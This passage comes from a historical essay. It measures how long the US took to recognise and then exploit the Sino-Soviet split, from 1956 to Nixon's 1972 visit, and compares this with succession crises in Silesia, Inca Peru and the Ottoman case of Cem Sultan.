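| Working analysts | Late 1956, Sino-Soviet Studies Group | About 10 months | About minus 20 months |
| Official estimates | 6 December 1960 | 4 years 9 months | 2 years 3 months |
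| Policymakers | January 1962, State Department planning meeting | About 5 years 11 months | About 3 years 5 months |

A stricter date for the analysts would be June 1959, when the first Esau study appeared, 3 years 3 months after the speech. Wang argues that the administration reached a consensus only after late 1962, which would add most of another year to the delay for policymakers.

Using a different start date changes every figure but not the gap between the groups. Policymakers accepted the split about five years after working analysts did. The government spent about four and a half years, from Khrushchev's speech to Dulles's briefing of 7 September 1960, waiting for hard evidence, so it would be unfair to blame the whole gap on stubbornness. For about another 16 months, until the planning meeting, it had the evidence but did not fully believe it. Better intelligence might have shortened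 the first period, but the second had little to do with intelligence.

### What other Western governments believed

There is far less evidence about Washington's allies. The British translated Soviet and Chinese broadcasts every day and sometimes analysed them, and Britain had recognised Mao's government while the United States refused to, but neither fact shows that British officials saw the split sooner. In early 1961 Ford and two CIA colleagues travelled to compare findings with the intelligence services of two European countries, but he doesn't name the countries or report their conclusions. He says that outside experts, among whom he lists the British writers G. F. Hudson, Roderick MacFarquhar and Edward Crankshaw, took up the subject after the CIA and the State Department. If Eisenhower described his conversations accurately, allied leaders were no quicker than he was to recognise the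 split in 1960. The six-year delay is therefore an American figure, and it would be risky to apply it to the West as a whole.

### Whether earlier recognition would have brought earlier action

Even if American leaders had believed the analysts in 1956, they might not have used the split years earlier, given what happened once they did believe the analysts.

The turning point came in January 1962, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk and his planners met to discuss a paper on the Sino-Soviet conflict. Walt Rostow, who had seen "no signs of incipient Titoism" in China in 1954, now called the split historic and unprecedented. James Thomson, a State Department official who took notes, recalled that "you could hear the ice of 12 years begin to snap and crackle". Even then, Rusk wondered whether China and the Soviet Union still had the same objectives.

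American officials became more certain of the split during 1962. Kochavi (2000), in *Washington's view of the Sino-Soviet split, 1961–63*, finds that intelligence advisers at first avoided calling the rift permanent, and that China specialists who joined the government in 1962 brought greater conviction. China's border war with India and the Cuban missile crisis, both in October 1962, completed the change. Officials then accepted the split as a fact and saw Moscow as less threatening than Beijing.

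Recognition of the split did affect American policy, but it directed attention to Moscow. In the summer of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a limited ban on nuclear tests, which worsened the Soviet quarrel with China. Several historians, including Gordon Chang and Lorenz Lüthi, see the treaty as a deliberate attempt to split the two powers further. Wang argues instead that Kennedy mainly wanted to stop China from getting the bomb and hoped the Soviets would keep enough influence over the Chinese to restrain them. Former officials whom Wan-chin Tai interviewed also denied any plan to drive the two apart. Wang's distinction matters for timing because a government can use a split without trying to widen it. If the treaty counts as use, Washington acted about a year and a half after the planning meeting.

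An approach to China took much longer, for reasons that had little to do with missing information. In 1963 some State Department officials hinted in speeches that the United States might be willing to reduce its hostility towards Beijing. Lyndon Johnson became president that November, and the war in Vietnam soon overwhelmed him. Moscow and Beijing were both helping the Vietnamese Communists, partly in competition with each other, but to many officials this looked like the old bloc acting together. The idea of a single enemy also helped justify the war. Top officials took no major steps towards China until Nixon became president.

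Vietnam also shows that a government can recognise a split and later overlook it. This had also happened after Acheson's remarks in 1950 and, more briefly, in Vienna. Recognising the split earlier might therefore have added less time to exploit it than the difference in dates suggests, because a government that recognised it in 1956 would have had to keep believing in it through the Quemoy crisis and everything after.

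The strongest argument that the delay mattered is that leaders who had long thought of China and the Soviet Union as rivals might have seen less at stake in Vietnam. But the officials who understood the split best were not asking for a bold move towards Beijing. In a July 1963 memorandum, the CIA advised against backing either power and recommended staying firm with both while playing them against each other when the chance arose. Domestic politics would also have made an approach to China difficult. Ford thinks that a Republican president could make one more easily than Democrats, whose opponents had blamed them for losing China. The fear that slowed recognition of the split in the 1950s would probably have slowed action too, even under a president who had believed the analysts from the start.

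## Measuring the delay in acting: from the Ussuri clashes of 1969 to Nixon in Beijing

The State Department's leaders accepted the Sino-Soviet split in January 1962, but no senior American official went to Beijing to exploit it until Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, arrived on 9 July 1971. That is an action delay of nine and a half years. The last part is the most instructive because by then the president wanted contact with China. Chinese and Soviet troops began shooting at each other on 2 March 1969. Kissinger reached Beijing 859 days later, and Nixon followed on 21 February 1972, 1,086 days after the first clash.

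Nixon had decided to seek better relations with China before the Ussuri clashes began. In October 1967 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States could not leave China outside the family of nations forever. *Getting to Beijing*, a collection of documents (Dube, 2011), includes a note from his first two days in office predicting no change in the short range and contact in the long range. On 1 February 1969 he told Kissinger to privately encourage the idea that the administration was exploring a renewal of friendly relations with China. Four days later Kissinger ordered a study of China policy. Nixon did not need to be persuaded that the split was real, so the 859 days measure how long a willing government took to act.

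### Fighting on the Ussuri

Zhenbao, which the Russians call Damansky, is a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards there and killed at least 31 of them. On 15 March the Soviets attacked with much larger forces but failed to drive the Chinese off. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) argues that Mao meant the ambush as a deterrent, to show Moscow that China would resist. Moscow had been building up its forces on the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as plain aggression, and for the next six months they alternated offers of talks with hints of nuclear war.

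The second battle shook Mao, who concluded that China was isolated. But when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to phone him on 21 March, the Chinese operator called Kosygin a revisionist and hung up. In April Moscow proposed border talks, and Beijing answered, "please calm down a little and do not get excited". China's leaders were busy with a party congress and, in Gerson's view, did not yet think a major war was likely.

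Washington was slow too. Officials finished a draft of the China study in late April and the final version on 8 August. The National Security Council discussed it on 14 August but made no decision. The U.S. State Department's historians, who published the papers, consider such meetings of limited importance, because nobody outside the White House knew how much Nixon wanted to reach the Chinese leaders directly and in secret. In June, he had ordered looser controls on trade with China.

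Nixon sent his first messages to China during a trip around the world. In Pakistan on 1 August he asked President Yahya Khan to tell Zhou Enlai, China's premier, that the United States would welcome an accommodation. In Romania a day or two later he asked the country's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, to mediate. Both governments were on good terms with Beijing, but Nixon had been so vague that the Pakistanis weren't sure what to do. According to an American diplomat, Yahya was debating whether to call in the Chinese ambassador or wait some months until he next saw Zhou. On 28 August a member of Kissinger's staff told Pakistan's ambassador, Agha Hilaly, that there was no hurry. The Romanian premier delivered Ceaușescu's message on 7 September, when he stopped in Beijing on his way to Ho Chi Minh's funeral in Hanoi.

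### How the opening nearly closed in autumn 1969

On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, in China's far west. Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer posing as a diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department. He asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman replied that the United States would be concerned and would want to keep out of it.

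In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, Burr (2001) published the record of this lunch and the argument that followed. Secretary of State William Rogers considered the question a curiosity and put the chance of a strike at less than 50 percent. Kissinger disagreed, saying that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, and thinks it threatened one to force China into negotiations.

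If the Soviet threats were meant to make China negotiate, they worked, with American help. On 27 August Richard Helms, the CIA's director, told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to a strike. He did not say where Washington stood. Chinese leaders had dismissed nuclear threats broadcast on Soviet radio in March, but they took this report seriously and the next day ordered the border provinces to prepare for war. On 11 September Zhou met Kosygin at Beijing airport. Kosygin had been on his way home from Ho Chi Minh's funeral when he learned, at a refuelling stop in Soviet Central Asia, that China had agreed to the meeting. The two men agreed to settle the border by negotiation, and formal talks began on 20 October.

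The two rivals were now talking, and Washington had not yet sent Beijing a clear message. China had also dropped its demand that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were unequal. CIA analysts wrote in November that Beijing had "flinched", but they did not expect a settlement. Chinese suspicion was already making one less likely. When Chinese Politburo members reviewed the minutes of the airport meeting, they found that Kosygin had never firmly ruled out a nuclear strike. Mao decided that the visit was cover for a surprise attack, like Japan's diplomacy before Pearl Harbor. In October most of the leadership left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert. The attack never came, but the first round of border talks ended in December without result.

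Washington deserves little credit for this escape. It had decided to stay neutral in public while Kissinger looked for ways to lean towards China. This made Mao and Zhou suspicious, and they wrongly concluded that the Americans supported Moscow and were waiting to join the war late, on the winning side.

### Whether the clashes led straight to Nixon's visit

Kissinger believed that the Soviets had started the fighting and accidentally given the United States its opening. Mao's biographer Philip Short thought that Mao had started the fighting to win over the Americans. In both versions the clashes led directly to rapprochement. Chen and Wilson's *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos* also links the clashes closely to rapprochement, but describes the confrontation with Moscow as only one of the most important reasons for China's decision.

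The historian Lorenz Lüthi rejects the direct account. He argues that in 1969 none of the three governments had a detailed policy towards the other two, or the means to carry one out, and that each confused at least one of the others. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his own party and officials, had left China unable to run a coherent foreign policy. The Soviets swung between threats and offers, and American signals before October were weak and contradictory.

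The best evidence for Lüthi's argument comes from four Chinese marshals whom Mao had asked to study world affairs. In their report of 11 July, four months after the clashes, they judged that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was likely to attack China on a large scale soon. They ranked the Soviet Union as the more serious threat, but they recommended preparing for war, making embassies more active and continuing to oppose both powers, and did not suggest approaching Washington.

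The marshals' advice changed after the battle in Xinjiang, Helms's briefing and Kosygin's visit. On 17 September they recommended responding positively, "when the timing is proper", to an American proposal to resume talks between ambassadors in Warsaw. One of them, Chen Yi, added ideas he called "wild". He wrote that China should propose talks at ministerial level or higher and set no preconditions, while keeping its position on Taiwan. He argued that the United States needed China against the Soviet Union and would probably accept.

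Lüthi's account fits these dates better. Fear of the Soviet Union pushed China first into talks with Moscow, in September 1969, and only later towards the Americans. Still, without the clashes Mao would have had much less reason to listen to Chen Yi.

### Warsaw, Cambodia and a second start

On 9 September 1969 Nixon told Walter Stoessel, his ambassador to Poland, to find a Chinese diplomat and say that the president wanted serious talks. It took Stoessel 85 days, until he cornered a Chinese interpreter at a reception in the Yugoslav embassy on 3 December. On 10 October Kissinger had sent word through Pakistan that the United States was withdrawing two destroyers from the Taiwan Strait. He presented this as an important concession, though Washington had already planned it to save money. The message took 35 days to reach Zhou Enlai. China responded by releasing two Americans whose yacht had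 strayed into its waters.

American and Chinese diplomats met in Warsaw on 20 January and 20 February 1970. At the second meeting the Chinese offered to receive a minister or a special presidential envoy in Beijing. The offer came 355 days after the first clash and well over a year before July 1971, when Kissinger finally used what was in substance the same invitation. The State Department wanted to go slowly, while Nixon and Kissinger wanted a high-level meeting without preconditions.

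They were still preparing the next step when a coup in Cambodia overthrew Prince Sihanouk on 18 March. Sihanouk took refuge in Beijing, and that spring American troops invaded Cambodia. China cancelled the next Warsaw meeting, and on 20 May, according to *Moscow, Beijing, and Détente* (2024), Mao suspended all further steps towards rapprochement. In early July the Chinese military tried to intercept an American intelligence aircraft a hundred miles off the coast. Kissinger told Nixon that a successful interception would have ended what little thaw there was.

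Both sides began signalling again that summer, but the Americans couldn't get a message through. In June they had an offer of talks ready for Vernon Walters, their defence attaché in Paris, to deliver, but by September he still hadn't done so. On 25 October Nixon asked Yahya, who was about to visit Beijing, to tell the Chinese that the United States would send an envoy. Zhou's reply, which welcomed an envoy, reached the White House on 9 December. Kissinger answered within a week, but his answer didn't reach Beijing until 5 January 1971.

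Washington then waited 112 days for a reply. Mao had told the American journalist Edgar Snow in December that Nixon could come "either as a tourist or as the president", but the interview was not published until April. That month Glenn Cowan, an American table tennis player, boarded the Chinese team's bus by mistake at the world championships in Japan. Photographers recorded a Chinese champion giving him a present, and two days later China invited the American team to visit. On 27 April Kissinger was about to try another go-between in Paris when Hilaly arrived with Zhou's "belated reply" (Burr 2002), which invited Nixon or an envoy to Beijing. Kissinger flew there secretly from Pakistan 73 days later and stayed until 11 July.

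### Where the 859 days went

The dates allow a rough division of the delay by its main cause.

| Period | Days | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March to 1 August 1969 | 152 | Domestic politics: reviews in Washington, a party congress in Beijing |
| 1 August to 3 December 1969 | 124 | Waiting for a channel |
| 3 December 1969 to 20 February 1970 | 79 | Waiting for the other side |
| 20 February to 20 May 1970 | 89 | Domestic politics: the White House and the State Department disagree |
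| 20 May to 25 October 1970 | 158 | Chance: the Cambodian coup and what followed |
| 25 October 1970 to 27 April 1971 | 184 | Waiting for the other side |
| 27 April to 9 July 1971 | 73 | Planning the trip |

Waiting for the other side took 263 days, or 31 percent of the total. Domestic politics took 241 days (28 percent), chance 158 (18 percent), the search for a channel 124 (14 percent) and planning 73 (8 percent).

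These causes overlap, so the percentages are approximate. Walters's failure in Paris was part of the search for a channel but falls in the period assigned to chance, and Cambodia had begun to interfere before 20 May. Nixon was also partly responsible for the lack of a channel, because he preferred slow messages through Pakistan to faster ones that his diplomats would read. By this count, a perfect channel to Beijing from August 1969 would have saved four months, or perhaps nine if it had also shortened the pause after Cambodia, which would still have left well over a year and a half of delay.

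The choice of Kissinger's trip as the first effective step is also debatable. If a material concession is enough, the date could be 7 November 1969, 250 days after the first clash, when Washington announced the end of its patrols in the Taiwan Strait. But the Americans wanted leverage over Moscow, and secret messages and small concessions gave them very little. Soviet leaders felt real pressure only after 15 July 1971, when Nixon announced Kissinger's visit and his own coming trip. Nixon's arrival the following February is too late, because the announcement had already changed Soviet behaviour.

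### How Moscow and Beijing made peace, 1982-1989

China and the Soviet Union held talks on their relations from September to November 1979 without progress. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December halted them for more than two years. In March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said in a speech in Tashkent that he was willing to improve relations, but some of his officials carried on as before. Chernyaev (1982), in *Entries from diary of CPSU International Department official Anatoly Chernyaev*, recorded his fury that an article submitted to a party journal that May was full of curses against China, as though Brezhnev had never made the speech.

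Regular Sino-Soviet consultations began in October 1982, three weeks before Brezhnev died. *End the past and open up the future*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the "three major obstacles" that Beijing wanted Moscow to remove: its support for Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia, its troops along the Chinese and Mongolian borders, and its occupation of Afghanistan. The two sides held twelve rounds of talks over almost six years. The Gorbachev Foundation likened some of them to a conversation between the deaf and the dumb.

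The Sino-Soviet talks made little progress until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In a speech in Vladivostok in July 1986 he made a major overture to China, and that year Moscow agreed to discuss the obstacles to normalisation. Trade between the two countries grew from $300 million in 1982 to $2.6 billion in 1986. The CIA, which had been slow to agree that the split had begun, also underestimated how close it was to ending. In July 1988 its analysts called Deng Xiaoping, by then China's top leader, perhaps the most important impediment to full normalisation, and expected China to soften its position after his death.

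Deng ended the feud ten months later, on 16 May 1989, when he met Gorbachev in Beijing and proposed that they announce the normalisation of relations between both the states and the parties. Gorbachev agreed, as the Los Angeles Times' *30-Year Feud Ended by Gorbachev, Deng* reported. About 50,000 protesters had gathered outside in Tiananmen Square. A Soviet record, *Meeting between Mikhail Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping (Excerpts)* (1989), shows that Deng had offered such a meeting three years earlier, if the obstacles could be overcome. He sent the offer through Romania's president, Ceaușescu, whom Nixon had also used as an intermediary in 1969.

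The meeting of May 1989 is the best closing date for the window, because it was a public settlement between the two leaders. By that date, the window had lasted about 33 years from Khrushchev's speech of 1956, or nearly 31 from the shelling of Quemoy in 1958, and 17 years and 10 months of it came after Kissinger's arrival. If the split lost its value once the rivals began to reconcile, the window closed earlier. Brezhnev's speech came 10 years and 8 months after Kissinger's arrival, and Gorbachev's came 15 years after it. There is some support for these earlier dates, because by 1988 the CIA believed that Moscow and Beijing were each using their better relations to gain leverage over Washington.

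### What the United States gained

Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's aides, later listed more flexibility in the world and more leverage over Moscow among Nixon's aims, according to The Diplomat's *Nixon's China Sell-Out* (2018). E-International Relations' *Nixon's Opening to China* quotes Kissinger describing Nixon's motive as a wish to "squeeze the Soviet Union into short-term help on Vietnam".

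Washington quickly gained leverage over Moscow. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had worried that the Americans and Chinese would use their relations to put pressure on Moscow, according to papers published by the National Security Archive. After the July 1971 announcement of Nixon's trip to Beijing, Soviet leaders pushed for a summit of their own, preferably before he went. They had to settle for May 1972, when the two governments signed SALT I, an agreement limiting nuclear arms. Pei (2022), in *Nixon Was Right to Gamble on China*, counts the agreement among the immediate gains. But Nixon had wanted arms talks with Moscow before he had any contact with Beijing, so the opening to China may have hastened the agreement rather than caused it. *“Playing a Game,” Finding a “Lever”* also argues that Nixon and Kissinger did less to play the two powers off against each other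 than to influence what their leaders thought and felt.

The results on Vietnam were poor. *Moscow, Beijing, and Détente* finds that Zhou refused to make concessions over Indochina in 1971 and again during Nixon's visit, and that China kept supplying Hanoi. Zhou did privately urge the North Vietnamese to negotiate, and they were furious about the American visits. Pei still thinks Nixon's visit changed their calculations. According to the chapter's summary, rapprochement even convinced Hanoi to launch its great offensive of spring 1972, but the chapter's own chronology shows that Hanoi had decided on the offensive by May 1971, before Kissinger went to Beijing.

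Historians also disagree about how much the United States conceded. Kissinger told Zhou at their first meeting that the United States did not support "two Chinas", and promised to withdraw two-thirds of its forces from Taiwan once the Vietnam War ended. In his memoirs he wrote that Taiwan came up only briefly, but Burr counted about nine pages on it in a 46-page record. The Association for Asian Studies' *The Nixon-Mao Summit* concludes that Nixon was willing to sacrifice much for short-term political gain. The secrecy also did harm, because Japan, an ally Washington had promised to consult, got no advance notice of the change.

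The largest claimed benefits are long-term. Pei writes that a near-alliance with China in the 1980s contributed to America's victory in the Cold War. Chen and Wilson trace one of the roots of the Soviet collapse to 1968 and 1969, partly because a hostile China overextended Soviet power. They may be right about the burden, but Moscow had been building up its forces on the Chinese border since the mid-1960s, before Nixon took office, so much of the benefit would probably have come to the United States even without Kissinger's trip. The gain that most clearly depended on the trip was an earlier summit with more eager Soviet leaders, which came within a year.

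## Succession crises that outsiders tried to use at once: Cem Sultan, Peru and Silesia

Outsiders can act quickly on a disputed throne because the dispute is easy to notice and the rivals may ask for foreign help themselves. Frederick II of Prussia invaded Silesia, a rich Austrian province, 57 days after Austria's ruler died. By comparison, Nixon took more than two years to get an envoy to Beijing when he wanted to use the Sino-Soviet split. Some outsiders still gained little from a disputed throne. From 1482, several Christian powers in turn held Cem Sultan, a claimant to the Ottoman throne, for more than twelve years in all, but they never conquered anything with his help.

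### Why a disputed throne lets outsiders in

Nobles and officers serve a ruler partly for the rewards he can give them. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, argue that they have little reason to stay loyal to a ruler without a successor, since he can't reward them after his death. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* explains that an obvious heir reduces this problem because elites can predict the next ruler and coordinate around him. If they can't predict who will win, each commander does well to wait, since backing the loser could get him executed and the winner will probably still need him. While part of the army holds back, a small foreign force can matter far more than it would against the whole realm.

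Claimants have good reason to invite foreign forces in, because a defeated claimant often can't go back to being a subject. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II had made it lawful for a new sultan to kill his brothers. A prince who could be killed if he lost had reason to promise a foreigner almost anything. Some foreigners backed a candidate, and a few, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), tried to win the throne for themselves.

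Studies with large samples also find this danger. Opalo, in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes research by Kokkonen and Sundell on 28 states over 800 years, which found that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war. *A Network of Thrones* found that wars were more frequent and longer after deaths that cut family ties between European rulers from 1495 to 1918. These studies count wars, though, and outsiders can't always exploit a civil war.

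### Silesia: 57 days from death to invasion

Charles VI, Holy Roman Emperor and ruler of the Habsburg lands, died in Vienna on 20 October 1740 without a son. In 1713 he had issued the Pragmatic Sanction, a decree that let a daughter inherit all his lands, and spent years getting other governments to accept it. According to a well-known story, his general Prince Eugene told him that a strong army and a full treasury would be a better guarantee. His daughter Maria Theresa, who was 23, inherited neither. The rulers of Bavaria and Saxony had married nieces of Charles and could claim some of the inheritance.

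Frederick had been king for less than five months when he heard the news on 26 October. Within days he told his foreign minister and his leading field marshal that he wanted Silesia, which bordered his lands. They suggested offering Maria Theresa his support in exchange for it. Frederick preferred to occupy the province first and negotiate afterwards. He had already given the army its orders when he told his foreign minister to work on the legal case. On 16 December he crossed the border with about 27,000 men, without declaring war. Austria had fewer than 8,000 soldiers in Silesia, and by the end of January they held only a few fortresses.

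His father, Frederick William I, had made this possible by leaving him about 80,000 trained soldiers, an enormous army for a kingdom of little more than two million people, and some eight million thalers in cash. Frederick therefore didn't have to recruit an army, borrow money or ask an assembly for taxes, and nobody in Berlin could overrule him. He was also lucky that Empress Anna of Russia died eight days after Charles and left a baby on the throne, so the neighbour most likely to interfere had a succession problem of its own.

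Other powers joined once the invasion looked like a success. On 10 April 1741 the Prussians beat an Austrian army at Mollwitz. France allied with Frederick in June. Bavaria attacked at the end of July, French troops crossed the Rhine in August and Saxony joined in September. Spain tried to take Habsburg lands in Italy.

The allies wanted different things, and Frederick put his own interests first. He made a secret truce with Austria in October 1741 and left the war in June 1742, keeping most of Silesia. He rejoined it in 1744 and left again in December 1745. Bavaria had already given up its claims in the Treaty of Füssen on 22 April 1745. The general peace at Aix-la-Chapelle on 18 October 1748 left Maria Theresa with most of her inheritance and Frederick with Silesia.

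The peace of 1748 is a better end date for this split than the first public settlement, which was the measure used for Yugoslavia. That settlement came at Füssen after four and a half years, but France and Spain kept fighting for pieces of the inheritance until 1748, and a Spanish prince did get Parma. By either date, Frederick acted before 4 percent of the window had passed. Keeping the province was much harder than taking it, and he was still fighting for it in 1763.

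### Peru: an invader who arrived during a civil war

Huayna Capac, the Inca emperor, died in about 1527, probably of smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spanish. His likely heir died around the same time. One son, Huáscar, took power in Cuzco, the capital, while his half-brother Atahualpa kept control of the army in the north. The Incas, like the Mughals in India, had no fixed rule giving the throne to the eldest son. War broke out in 1529, and in about April 1532 Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar near Cuzco.

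Francisco Pizarro had already visited the Inca port of Tumbes when the Spanish crown licensed him to conquer Peru in July 1529. He knew nothing of the Inca war of succession when he planned the expedition. Returning to Tumbes in the spring of 1532, he found the town in ruins and learned that the war had destroyed it. In September he marched inland with 168 men. Atahualpa was camped with tens of thousands of soldiers near Cajamarca, in the northern highlands. On 16 November Pizarro invited him into the town square, ambushed his mostly unarmed escort and took him prisoner.

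By a strict definition Pizarro was seven months late, since Atahualpa had already defeated his brother Huáscar. But Atahualpa had not yet won over the people he had beaten. His side had massacred the Cañari, a northern people who had supported Huáscar, and killed many of Huáscar's relatives in Cuzco. The survivors wanted revenge. While a prisoner of the Spanish, Atahualpa had Huáscar killed so that they couldn't put him on the throne. The Spanish collected a huge ransom, executed Atahualpa in mid-1533 and marched on Cuzco, presenting themselves as its liberators. There they installed Manco Inca, another son of Huayna Capac. The Huanca of the central highlands supplied the Spanish with food, porters and soldiers, and the Cañari and Chachapoya also fought alongside them.

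Manco soon discovered that his allies intended to rule. The Pizarro brothers robbed and humiliated him, and in May 1536 he besieged Cuzco with a very large army. About 190 Spaniards and their Andean allies held out for about ten months. Another of Manco's armies attacked Lima and failed. The split closed only partly, because although Manco united much of the central and southern empire against the Spanish, the Cañari, the Chachapoya and some of the Inca nobility, including his half-brother Paullu, stayed on the Spanish side. Manco retreated to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where his successors held out until 1572.

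Historians disagree about what made the conquest possible. Jared Diamond stresses steel, horses and disease, and treats the civil war as a result of the epidemic. John Hemming thought Inca foot soldiers could do almost nothing against cavalry on open ground. Waldemar Espinoza Soriano gave much more weight to Andean allies, above all the Huanca, who later filed detailed claims in Spanish courts for everything they had supplied. Matthew Restall credits a combination of disease, native disunity and steel swords.

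Each explanation fits some stages of the conquest better than others. The Spanish had few local allies at Cajamarca, so surprise, horses and steel probably explain Atahualpa's capture. Those advantages explain the next four years poorly. In 1536 the Spanish had the same weapons and more men in Peru than in 1532, yet they nearly lost Cuzco once much of the population turned on them together. The comparison isn't perfect, because Manco's soldiers had also learned to fight cavalry by flooding fields and rolling boulders into gorges, but it suggests that division among the Incas' subjects mattered at least as much as Spanish weapons. Disease mattered most before the Spanish arrived, by opening the succession.

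### Cem Sultan: payments and restraint, but no conquest

Mehmed II died on 3 May 1481. His two surviving sons, Bayezid and Cem, were governing provinces in Anatolia, and the throne would normally go to whichever reached the capital first with the support of its leading men. The janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, favoured Bayezid and murdered the grand vizier, who favoured Cem. Bayezid took the throne later that month. Cem seized the city of Bursa and proposed dividing the empire, which would have benefited its neighbours. Bayezid refused, and his army defeated Cem at Yenişehir on about 20 June, seven weeks after their father's death.

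Cem fled to the nearest outsider who might use him, Qaytbay, the Mamluk sultan of Egypt and Syria. According to *Qaytbay's Diplomatic Dilemma* (Hattox 2002), the news reached Cairo on 28 July at the earliest, 86 days after Mehmed's death. Qaytbay welcomed Cem with gifts but stayed seated to avoid treating him as a fellow ruler. He could send Cem back to be killed, keep him under guard, let him go, or give him an army. He put off the decision until early 1482, when he grudgingly let Cem leave to try again.

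Some modern historians believe Qaytbay gave Cem 40,000 ducats and several thousand soldiers. Hattox doubts it because Bayezid's chroniclers, who had every reason to complain about such help, never mentioned it, and nobody recorded any Mamluk prisoners or survivors after Cem's next defeat. The lack of records doesn't prove the soldiers weren't there, but several thousand would be hard to overlook. Bayezid still resented the limited support Qaytbay did give, which contributed to the war between the two empires from 1485 to 1491.

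Cem lost again in the spring of 1482, and on 29 July he reached Rhodes. The island belonged to the Knights of St John, a Catholic military order that the Ottomans had besieged two years before. Cem offered Christendom perpetual peace if he won the throne. The order's grand master, Pierre d'Aubusson, made a safer deal with Bayezid, who agreed to pay about 40,000 ducats a year as long as the Knights kept his brother locked up. They moved Cem to France, and in 1489 Pope Innocent VIII obtained him in return for favours that included a cardinal's hat for d'Aubusson. Cancila (2019) notes that the payments became a regular income in the papal accounts. Cem's upkeep cost the pope only about 15,000 ducats a year, so his keepers profited as long as they did not use him against Bayezid.

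Cem's keepers also gained some safety. In 1490 Bayezid promised not to attack Rhodes, Rome or Venice, and he went to war with Venice in 1499, four years after Cem's death. His restraint seems to have protected Cem's keepers and their neighbours more than Christendom as a whole, because he took two important fortresses in Christian Moldavia in 1484, while the Knights held his brother. Hattox therefore goes too far in writing that the Ottoman advance against Christendom stopped for twelve years. Some of Bayezid's restraint may also have come from his war with the Mamluks, though Hattox thinks that quiet in Europe freed him to fight them.

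Tansel writes that Innocent had sought Cem for a crusade as well as to threaten Bayezid, but he needed other people's soldiers and money. The German clergy refused to pay a crusade tax, and Florence found an excuse not to contribute to a fleet. The king of Hungary, Matthias Corvinus, had a strong army near the Ottoman border and badly wanted Cem. When he couldn't get Cem, he produced a false claimant who was supposedly Mehmed's brother. Matthias died in April 1490, and the plans for a crusade stalled.

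A ruler controlled both Cem and a large army only once. In January 1495 Charles VIII of France, who was marching on Naples and talking of a crusade, forced Pope Alexander VI to hand Cem over. Cem died in Naples about four weeks later. Many people suspected poison, partly because of a letter in which Bayezid supposedly offered Alexander 300,000 ducats to have Cem killed. Cancila leaves open whether the published correspondence is authentic.

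An army might not have helped much anyway. Cem had little support at court, and after 1482 nobody in the empire was fighting for him. The split that an invader could have joined had lasted less than fifteen months. After that, the Christian powers had only a chance of starting a new one. Preventing that was worth 40,000 ducats a year to Bayezid, but using it to gain territory would have been very expensive for them.

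### What separated fast use from none

The table's dates for the Ottoman case reflect the Knights' point of view, and the payments count as first use because the conquest never happened.

| | Silesia | Peru | Cem Sultan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (t0) | Charles VI dies, 20 October 1740 | Huayna Capac dies, about 1527 | Mehmed II dies, 3 May 1481 |
| Recognition (t1) | Frederick hears, 26 October 1740 | Pizarro learns of the war, spring 1532 | Cem lands on Rhodes, 29 July 1482 |
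| First use (t2) | Invasion, 16 December 1740 | Atahualpa's capture, 16 November 1532 | Deal on custody, March 1483 |
| Closing (t3) | General peace, 18 October 1748 | Siege of Cuzco, May 1536 (partial) | Cem dies, February 1495 |
| Window (W) | 8 years | About 9 years | 13 years 10 months |
| Recognition delay (R) | 6 days | About 5 years | 1 year 3 months |
| Action delay (A) | 51 days | About 6 months | About 8 months |
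| Remaining time (U) | 7 years 10 months | About 3½ years | About 12 years |

Pizarro's recognition delay is long because he was in Panama or Spain for most of it, but he acted within months of hearing about the war. He and Frederick had both assembled their soldiers before they knew of a split they could exploit. Neither had to persuade anyone else, because Frederick was king and Pizarro was months away from any superior who could have stopped him.

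Bavaria had the same opportunity as Prussia and a better claim to the inheritance, but it attacked 284 days after Charles's death, five times as long as Frederick took. Its ruler had a small army and little money, so he had to wait for the French. Their chief minister, Cardinal Fleury, wanted to stay out of the war, while a party at court pressed for it. Everyone in Europe knew that Charles was dead, so Prussia's advantage did not come from better information.

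Qaytbay is harder to explain, because he had a professional army near the border and could decide for himself, yet he did almost nothing. The reason seems to be that he had less to gain than Frederick, who wanted a province that his own troops could hold. Qaytbay would have been fighting to put Cem on the throne, and his only reward would have been Cem's gratitude, which Hattox thinks he was too shrewd to rely on.

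Acting fast didn't guarantee success either. When King John of England died in October 1216, the French crown prince, Louis, already had an army in the country and the support of many rebel barons. But their quarrel had been with John, and his heir was nine years old. The boy's regent reissued Magna Carta, the charter of rights the barons had fought for, and the rebels began to change sides. Louis gave up his claim in September 1217, eleven months after John's death.

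## A slow case: the East India Company and the break-up of Mughal power, 1707-1765

Frederick II took 57 days to turn a disputed inheritance into an invasion, but the English East India Company, which held the monopoly on English trade with Asia, took half a century to turn the break-up of Mughal power into control of a large province. The Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, who ruled almost all of India, died on 3 March 1707, and his sons immediately fought over the throne. The Company gained control of Bengal, its first large province, at the battle of Plassey on 23 June 1757, but did not gain the legal right to its taxes until 1765.

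### What the Company could not do against Aurangzeb

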